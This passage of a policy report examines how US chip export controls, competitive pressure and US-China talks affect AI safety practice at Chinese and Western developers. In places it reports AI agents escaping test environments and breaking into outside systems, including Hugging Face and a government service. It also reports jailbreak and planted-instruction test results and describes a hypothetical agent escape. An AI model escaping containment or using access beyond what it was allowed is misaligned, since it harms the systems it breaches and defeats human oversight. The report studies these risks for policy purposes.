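|---|---|---|
| Opponent had just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, if both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
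| Change in the effect of a step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

When a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. This is the stronger finding, although it narrowly missed significance in a separate analysis planned in advance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the model that includes first-round choices, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. When the model left out first-round choices, the effect was not statistically significant. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler models that ignored these combinations also linked being ahead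 with more Unsafe choices, though not significantly.

A player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent, so the player who was behind was the more cautious member of each pair. That difference in caution could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. Assigning some players a head start at random would have avoided this problem.

### From races to real programs

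The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to a risk-taking opponent than about how they respond to isolation. Both players saw each other's progress and choices, and neither lost access to equipment or advice. Because losers could not suffer a setback, players who were behind had little to lose by taking risks, whereas the operator of an isolated reactor can have an accident without winning anything. A player deciding alone with a few pounds at stake is also very different from a state or a company, where engineers, regulators and managers may disagree about a risk.

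The models leave out the knowledge that a competitor can lose through isolation. They assume that each competitor can be as safe as it chooses if it accepts the delay or pays for the work. However, isolated engineers may not know about a danger that others have already discovered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following country, does assume that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, but that figure is an input to the model and doesn't measure the effect of isolation.

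Many isolated programs were also not in this kind of race. Karachi's operators had no rival to beat. China's rocket engineers wanted to catch up, but they could not do that with rockets that exploded, so making the rockets more reliable also improved their performance. Protecting villages from falling rocket stages did not improve performance, and China took less care over it.

AI fits the race models better, because many people in governments and companies expect a large advantage from being first. Chinese developers are months rather than years behind American ones, so they look more like the capable laggard that might gamble than the hopeless one that gives up. Whether they would gamble depends on how much they fear losing and whether they think taking risks would help them win, and neither the models nor the experiment measured these.

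## Chinese AI developers under chip and access restrictions

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies have therefore built nearly all of their chatbots and AI agents under restrictions and have almost no earlier safety record for comparison. A better comparison is with American and European companies that also trail the leaders but can buy any chips they can afford.

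### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licenses to export the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them to China. BIS has expanded both controls since October 2022, though not steadily, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 2023 the chip rule has also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS restated this in May 2026 to clear up confusion over a later rule (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

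In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all, to the Entity List. Factories need a license to send chips to these companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 BIS also listed Z.ai, a Beijing developer of AI models then known as Zhipu.

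The US government has changed its policy on selling weaker chips to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits, and three months later it let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS went from presuming it would refuse such licenses to judging them case by case. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter but said in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's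 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the export controls, according to BIS (2026). Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. By comparison, leading developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a model. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

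Access to American AI models depends more on the companies that make them. In January 2025, BIS issued a control on exporting model weights, a model's trained parameters, then declined to enforce it, and the November rule formally ended it. But Anthropic said in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. The government can also restrict access to a model. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

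American export rules generally do not cover published research, so American and Chinese engineers can read each other's safety papers. Giving a Chinese developer private technical help is riskier because it can require a license, especially if the developer is on the U.S. Entity List, as Z.ai is. The Americans who reviewed China's 1996 rocket failure needed a license for that kind of help.

### What still gets through

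Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by power use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and 1 million chips. Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) reports that American authorities disrupted a $160 million smuggling network in December 2025 and announced a $2.5 billion smuggling prosecution in March 2026.

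Renting Nvidia chips abroad was legal, or at least widely treated as legal. Companies such as Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of them into data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Analysts who attended China's main AI conference in July 2026 reported that the best Chinese models were still trained largely on rented foreign chips (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Engineers there put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, but Z.ai had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware.

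Knowledge reaches Chinese developers more easily than chips do. They can read papers, and they can also train a model on the answers of a stronger American one, a method called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formed a coalition to stop it. Distillation can copy some of a model's skills, but it doesn't give Chinese developers the original developer's records of how the model was tested or what went wrong.

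With these workarounds, the best Chinese models have stayed close to the American ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes any models that American companies have built but not released.

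### Safety practice since 2022

Safety work in China grew while the restrictions tightened. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and judged that their quality and relevance had improved substantially. In February 2025, China launched a network of institutions that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

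Company promises have been less reliable. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese developers have signed domestic safety commitments, but DeepSeek was absent from a second round in 2025. Several had also signed the 2024 Seoul summit pledge to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. None of the Chinese signers had kept that pledge when AI Frontiers reviewed it, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a framework, along with the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

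Some companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had created a safety department, and Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. This is a real change for a company that had published little about its safety testing. But the evaluation was probably not a check before release, since it came out in late November and the model's name suggests a version from August 13.

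Incidents are harder to track. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, discusses cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and breaking into other systems, including one involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 and another in which an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One case from each country can't show which country has more such incidents. China has standards for responding to AI emergencies, but they mention the dangers of the most advanced models only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

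### Ratings and government tests

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the most detailed recent comparison in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The overall score runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published safety framework |
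|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
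| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them. "Current harms" covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use. The three leaders were already well ahead of the other companies in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Since then, Z.ai's grade has fallen from D to D−, and DeepSeek's from D to F.

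These grades measure openness as well as care. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, and it also scored highest, despite being on the Entity List. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with the institute's politics more than it measures testing. The organizers tried to be fair to Chinese companies. They briefed the graders on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, runs a safety institute in Beijing. Because of the June cutoff, the grades also leave out DeepSeek's outside evaluation and Z.ai's staged release.

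In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, repeats that figure in arguing that Chinese AI threatens American security.

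CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it had some interest in an unflattering result. The models it tested are also more than a year old. But Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. A think tank linked to the Chinese state, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem, reported that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

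### Trailing without restrictions

Chinese developers do worse than the American leaders on most of these measures, but so do some companies that face no chip restrictions. Meta, xAI and Mistral averaged 0.77 in the institute's index, compared with 0.74 for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral had no safety framework, failed in risk assessment and ranked last, although it can buy Nvidia's best chips and is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

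Nine companies are too few for a statistical test, and the averages hide differences. Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while none of the three Chinese companies has. Without Meta, the other two Western companies would average 0.49, and the Chinese group would look better by comparison. Still, isolation alone can't easily explain the pattern, because whatever makes companies outside the top three careless or uncommunicative seems to affect Western and Chinese companies alike. They may have smaller safety teams, or see dangerous capabilities as the leaders' problem. The leaders may also be unusual. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its record is a poor guide to how an average company with plenty of chips behaves.

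All three Chinese companies got failing grades for risk assessment, but each did at least as well as Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms. Chinese regulation is a likely reason for the difference, because it makes companies test what their models say to the public.

### Registration and content rules

A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six ministries issued in 2023. Sun reports that 748 services had registered by the end of 2025, and that another 435 applications built on registered models had gone through a separate filing. Applicants submit a self-assessment of more than 100 pages. They must document where the training data came from, test the model against 31 listed risks and explain how they will respond when the model produces forbidden output. A company that skips registration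 can be fined, suspended or removed from app stores.

The 31 risks include discrimination, privacy violations and political content that the state forbids, but not helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, so they leave out models that a company uses only internally, where an agent could still cause harm. A Chinese company can therefore do a lot of mandatory testing but almost none of the testing that the Future of Life Institute looks for under risk assessment. The institute's graders thought the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. One grader called leaving the most extreme risks to the government "complete passivity".

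These rules would probably exist without sanctions. China has long censored films, games and publications, and Sun describes the AI rules as extending that system to the data and design of the product. Even within their scope, the rules don't fully replace a company's own caution, because Chinese authorities enforce them in campaigns that a Concordia report, quoted in *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, calls "selective and uneven".

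The government has begun to pay attention to more extreme dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 a state-backed testing institution added them to its benchmark and China's main AI standards body set up a working group on safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a program that lets companies sign up for assessment by a government think tank. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. But much of this remains voluntary. The AI clause that China added to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, created no new legal requirements, and the think tank that tested coding models had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

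### Does scarce compute crowd out testing?

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls make AI less safe. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires running it many times, and developers short of compute are more likely to test less thoroughly. The controls also make engineers spend time adapting each model to Huawei's chips.

The people making this argument want the controls lifted, so it needs independent support. The effect of the controls also depends on how much compute safety testing requires. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses two for safety tests. If controls cut its supply to 50, it can keep the same tests by raising their share from 2 percent to 4 percent, which is a sacrifice but possible. If good testing took 30 units, it would need 60 percent of the remaining compute, and managers would almost certainly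 cut it. Nobody has published figures showing which case is closer for Chinese developers.

Chip controls may reduce how thoroughly a Chinese company tests its models, but they are a poor explanation for why it has published no rules about when to test. Writing a safety framework, setting up a channel for whistleblowers and answering the Future of Life Institute's questions take no chips, yet Alibaba and DeepSeek did none of these things. Neither did the French company Mistral. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, meanwhile, had enough compute to test for dangerous capabilities and published the results.

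The November rule could provide better evidence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models abroad, where they may still be able to rent chips in smaller quantities. If companies that relied on rented chips begin to test less, but those that trained on Huawei hardware do not, the argument about scarcity would look stronger.

### Pressure to catch up

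In some race models, a capable competitor that is slightly behind takes more risks. Chinese developers are in that position, but their recent behavior does not clearly match the prediction. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying full access and losing time against American rivals. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the conference report, thinks Beijing does not see a lead of a few months as decisive. Its priority is to spread AI through the economy and sell it abroad. A company that shares this view has less reason to take risks to be first.

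Pressure from competitors is easier to document among the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some made a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies are ahead, or at least unrestricted, so fear of being overtaken can evidently weaken safety rules even at companies that are not isolated.

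Open-weight releases may be a stronger link between isolation and risk. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its refusals. Giving a model away could appeal to a company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide, since users supply their own hardware. Loke argues that American restrictions since 2018 pushed China toward openness as a strategy. But another contributor, Alvin Wang Graylin, thinks commercial motives matter more than political ones. Executives at Chinese laboratories said that the government had not pressed them to close their models and that Alibaba kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Meta and Mistral, which faced no chip restrictions, also built their reputations on open-weight models. Any company that is behind has a reason to release its weights, because doing so can win users who would otherwise choose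 a better closed model.

### Lost contact and distrust

Chinese AI researchers have lost much less contact with foreigners than Soviet reactor designers did. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, took part in a Concordia forum in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese scientists publish in English, and Chinese developers release models that foreigners can test without asking permission, whereas a Soviet engineer in 1983 could not have published the RBMK reactor's design for foreigners to examine.

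Contact does not give independent evaluators routine access to models before release. In the United States and Britain, groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have begun to take on this role. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the Chinese organization best equipped for it, but it also develops models and does commercial work, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models. An evaluator that competes with the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest in any country. American controls did not cause these problems, and China would not need foreign chips to give an independent body the legal power to demand access.

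Distrust has done clearer damage. At the Shanghai conference, Chinese participants said Washington would make more compute available if it really cared about safety, and they doubted it would keep its agreements. Zilan Qian argues in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that when Americans present chip controls as a safety measure, their Chinese colleagues become suspicious of the whole subject. A researcher who sees "safety" as a justification for keeping China behind may also dismiss a sound warning about biological weapons.

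However, this distrust has not stopped AI safety from getting more attention in China. Chinese safety papers, testing institutions and official warnings multiplied while the controls tightened between 2022 and 2026. President Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe and controllable at the conference in 2026, and an AI safety researcher there joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". The contributors disagree about how much has changed. Paul Triolo saw a major evolution in Chinese thinking since the year before, while Graylin found that companies still mostly treated safety as regulatory compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Both could be right, since institutes and officials can change their views before companies change their practices. Distrust seems to obstruct agreements with Washington more than it prevents safety research in China.

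### Dependence on Beijing

Sun argues that chip controls make Chinese companies more dependent on their government. When foreign chips are scarce, companies use more Chinese ones, which local governments subsidize. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not. Companies then build their software around the subsidized chips, which makes switching expensive. As they depend more on the state, they have more reason to anticipate what it wants, including acquiring American capabilities by distillation. That leads the US government to tighten the controls again.

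Beijing does subsidize these companies, but it had enough power over them without the subsidies. Sun's own example is Manus, a Chinese-founded company that moved to Singapore, took American investment and built its product on American models. It depended on Beijing about as little as a Chinese AI company could. The Chinese government still blocked its $2 billion sale to Meta in April 2026, after barring its founders from leaving China. Chinese governments have also used subsidies and market access to steer companies since the early 2000s. Chip controls probably increase a dependence that already existed. Sun adds that the cycle would break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

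It is also uncertain whether dependence on the government makes AI less safe. If the government cares mainly about forbidden political content, companies will focus on that. But if it starts to require tests for biological weapons or loss of control, their dependence would help it enforce the requirement. DeepSeek, which the conference report describes as now partly state-owned, could find such a demand much harder to resist than an American company would.

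### The case that controls make AI safer

Supporters of the controls can accept much of this and still argue that the controls reduce the total hazard. Even if the controls somewhat weakened the safeguards on every Chinese model, there could be fewer powerful models, running on fewer chips and arriving later. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, compares this to limiting nuclear weapons. Most people think the world is safer when fewer countries can build a bomb, even if the restrictions offend the countries that cannot. The essay concedes that controls create winners and losers, and that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help design them.

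Delay is especially valuable when models are open-weight. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in the software that runs most of the world's computers, and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A company that keeps such a model closed can warn software makers first. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, anyone can download it. If Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity, software makers have about six months to fix the vulnerabilities. A good safety framework at the Chinese developer matters less after release, because users can remove the safeguards. If controls lengthen the delay by even a few months, they could prevent more harm than better testing at DeepSeek would.

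A larger lead could also let the leading companies slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they favor having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. That condition would matter less if no Chinese company were close. So far, though, there is little evidence that a lead makes companies more cautious. American companies led throughout the first half of 2026 and still weakened their promises. Their closest competitors were usually each other, and chip controls on China don't reduce that competition.

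Controls also don't have to end engagement. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* points out that while the US government restricts chips, organizations such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers about safety, and that these talks have helped spread safety frameworks. It also notes that Chinese companies have their own reasons to fear a dangerous AI. The growth of Chinese safety research under restrictions supports this, but the evidence is limited because no one knows how much faster the research might have grown without them.

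### Self-sufficiency and lost leverage

Critics reply that the delay is smaller than it looks and will not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling weakens the controls and that developers can get better results from the same hardware by improving their methods, as DeepSeek did. The controls also give China a reason to build its own complete chip industry. Graylin, who thinks the controls do hurt China, warns that Chinese workarounds can become permanent, even though the next American administration can change the rules. Members of Congress have seen projections that China will make chips as good as Nvidia's H200 by 2028. That would be five years after Nvidia announced the H200, a gap that supporters of the controls count as a success.

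Self-sufficiency matters for safety because it removes a foreign supplier's power to set conditions. Finland got a safer reactor from the Soviet Union by making demands as a customer, and a seller of scarce chips could make demands too. When BIS began approving H200 sales in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that American customers had enough chips, have the chips tested in the United States and screen buyers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. None of those conditions covered how the buyer tests its AI models. The US government could have asked for a published safety framework or an outside evaluation, much as the European Union tells a banned airline what to fix.

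*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes that the United States sell China no chips but let Chinese companies rent computing power widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses. A data center operator can cut off a customer overnight, but nobody can recall a smuggled chip or supervise a cluster of Huawei processors in Inner Mongolia. The November 2026 rule instead restricted large rentals. BIS can still license them and could attach safety conditions, but developers that finish moving to Chinese chips will have no reason to accept those conditions.

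## Sharing AI safety knowledge while restrictions stay in place

In 2026 the United States began new talks with China about AI safety while tightening its chip controls. The talks test whether a government can withhold a technology and still share what it knows about using it safely. So far the two countries have agreed mainly to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which is a smaller step than sharing safety methods.

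### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

President Trump and President Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, but reports differ on the outcome. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) says they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) says they discussed an official dialogue but did not formalize it.

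US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific proposal when he met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20. Under it, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Those controls were the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss. Relations were also tense because, twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

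On September 26, after a summit in Washington, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). China described the November talks as an AI dialogue, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

In a November 10 speech on the American plans, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

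Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

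The clearest result was about weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much further, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target might break the first version but not the second. Xinhua's report did not mention a military agreement. Neither report mentioned the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods, so the meeting seems to have settled little about how AI companies should work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

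### When to send an alert

As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

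Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American electricity company. A quick warning from the Chinese government could prevent American retaliation, but only if American officials believed it. They might doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. They would be more likely to believe a warning that came from officials they already knew and included details they could check. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends naming contacts and agreeing on categories of incident in advance.

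Earlier crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A high threshold for alerts would work against that habit, since officials might go years without using the channel.

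Two incidents from 2026 show why the threshold for sharing information matters. In June an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were not open to the public. In July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither attack was on China, so a channel limited to national security threats might not have covered either. Yet Chinese companies also build agents and could have learned from how these agents got out.

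The channel is therefore closer to a military hotline than to the incident reporting that nuclear operators do through WANO. A hotline helps governments understand each other's intentions, but it does not help other developers avoid repeating an accident. Before the September talks, Nikkei reported that the Americans also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, which would be more like incident reporting. But Lim and Kok point out that the alert plan leaves out private companies, which have most of the knowledge.

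### Four areas of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together without much risk. They assess four areas for the danger that joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The table combines the first two of these dangers.

| Area | Could it make AI more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner abuse it? |
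|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data center | Rarely | Yes, if inspectors see hardware or security systems | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols: written rules and good practice | Hardly, if they record what everyone already knows | Hardly, if they avoid military subjects | Not directly, but a country may push rules that favor its own companies |
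| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Yes, because the same tools can build stronger models | Sometimes | Yes, by misusing the computers or tampering with software |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Yes, for some testing techniques | Yes, for tests of hacking and similar skills | Yes, if joint tests give it access to models |

They conclude that protocols and research on verification are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. This conclusion rests on their judgments about risk, not on measurements of what happened when countries tried sharing. They did not compare the benefits, so the easiest area to share may not be the most useful.

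By this standard, the incident channel is one of the easier kinds of cooperation. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could be easy or hard, depending on what is exchanged. A rule that companies must test a model before release is a protocol, so it would be easier to share than the test questions and the skill of getting accurate answers from them, which are part of evaluation.

### An incident form and a testing technique

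A common standard for reporting incidents is one of the safer things to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before a company has to report it, and who should receive which information. A report might cover whether the model was in testing or public use, which limits it bypassed, which outside systems it reached, how long it took anyone to notice, and how they stopped it.

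A company could answer all of these questions without revealing the model's parameters or how it trained the model. If the agent had exploited a software vulnerability, the company would have to leave out that vulnerability until someone fixed it. The two governments could start by collecting reports separately, using the same definitions, and later compare totals and exchange selected cases. The standard still might not work, because it would not make accidents any harder for a government to hide.

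Elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's full ability, are much riskier to share. Testers looking for dangerous skills want to know the most a model can do, so they try different instructions and tools until it performs as well as possible. One early technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Someone who learns such a technique for testing can also use it to make a model more capable.

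Suppose a Chinese model completes 20 of 100 difficult hacking tasks when given plain instructions, and 60 when an American laboratory applies its best techniques. If the Americans share only the tasks, the Chinese developer will measure 20 and may release a model far more dangerous than it thinks. If they also share the techniques, the developer will measure 60 but will also learn how to triple the model's performance.

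The Americans could instead test the model themselves and tell the developer only the score. They can do this without permission once a company has released an open-weight model, but a warning would then come too late to stop the release. To get the warning in time, the developer would have to give them the model before release, which requires trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep test data private, which might reduce the trust each side needs.

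### How far the weapons comparison goes

Some AI safety methods resemble the early nuclear locks in Ding's study, which Washington could share just by describing them. A Chinese company can read an American safety framework and write its own, or download open-source testing software such as Inspect, which the British government's AI institute built. It could also adopt a published standard for protecting model weights from theft.

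Other methods depend on the details of a particular system, as the later warhead devices did. To find out why an agent escaped, investigators may need its activity records, the code of the test environment and long conversations with the people who ran it. Tests for help with biological weapons draw on dangerous knowledge, and an inspector in a data center may see how its owner guards it. Much of the skill is probably tacit too, since a tester has to judge when a model has shown everything it can do. Under Ding's theory, rivals will manage this kind of work only after their engineers have spent time together on easier subjects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

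But AI is a much more open field than warhead design. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers have written more papers since 2017 with co-authors in China than with co-authors in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. So even fairly complex ideas can reach China without any government deciding to send them.

Outsiders can also download and test many Chinese models, whereas no American had examined a Chinese warhead. But Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models. Outsiders also cannot learn from a downloaded model what its developer tested before release or which stronger models the developer has kept private.

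AI safety methods can be harder to separate from performance than warhead locks are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This makes the model both more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. Companies therefore adopt such methods without persuasion, but a government trying to stay ahead has more reason to withhold them.

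Government laboratories held the secrets of warhead safety, so officials could order them to help. But the most advanced AI safety work takes place in competing companies. OpenAI might hesitate to give a Chinese rival a testing method that it had not given Anthropic, even if Washington approved.

### Leaks, cover and bargaining

Critics of the talks worry that American experts will reveal more than they intend. Former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That alone is a weak answer, because Chinese officials can learn about American AI in the same way, and the country that is ahead has more to lose. Choosing the subject carefully is better protection, since officials can define a serious incident, for example, without American companies explaining how they train their models.

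A government might also attend talks to look responsible while its companies carried on as before. The only remedy is to judge each country by what its companies do. In joint work on verification, a partner could hide a flaw in the tool meant to catch its cheating. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

The evidence from China is mixed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, cites a new report from a committee linked to China's internet regulator as a sign that Beijing is ready to address cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An official report is easy to publish, so the outside evaluation that DeepSeek paid for is better evidence of change, though nobody has shown that the talks led to it.

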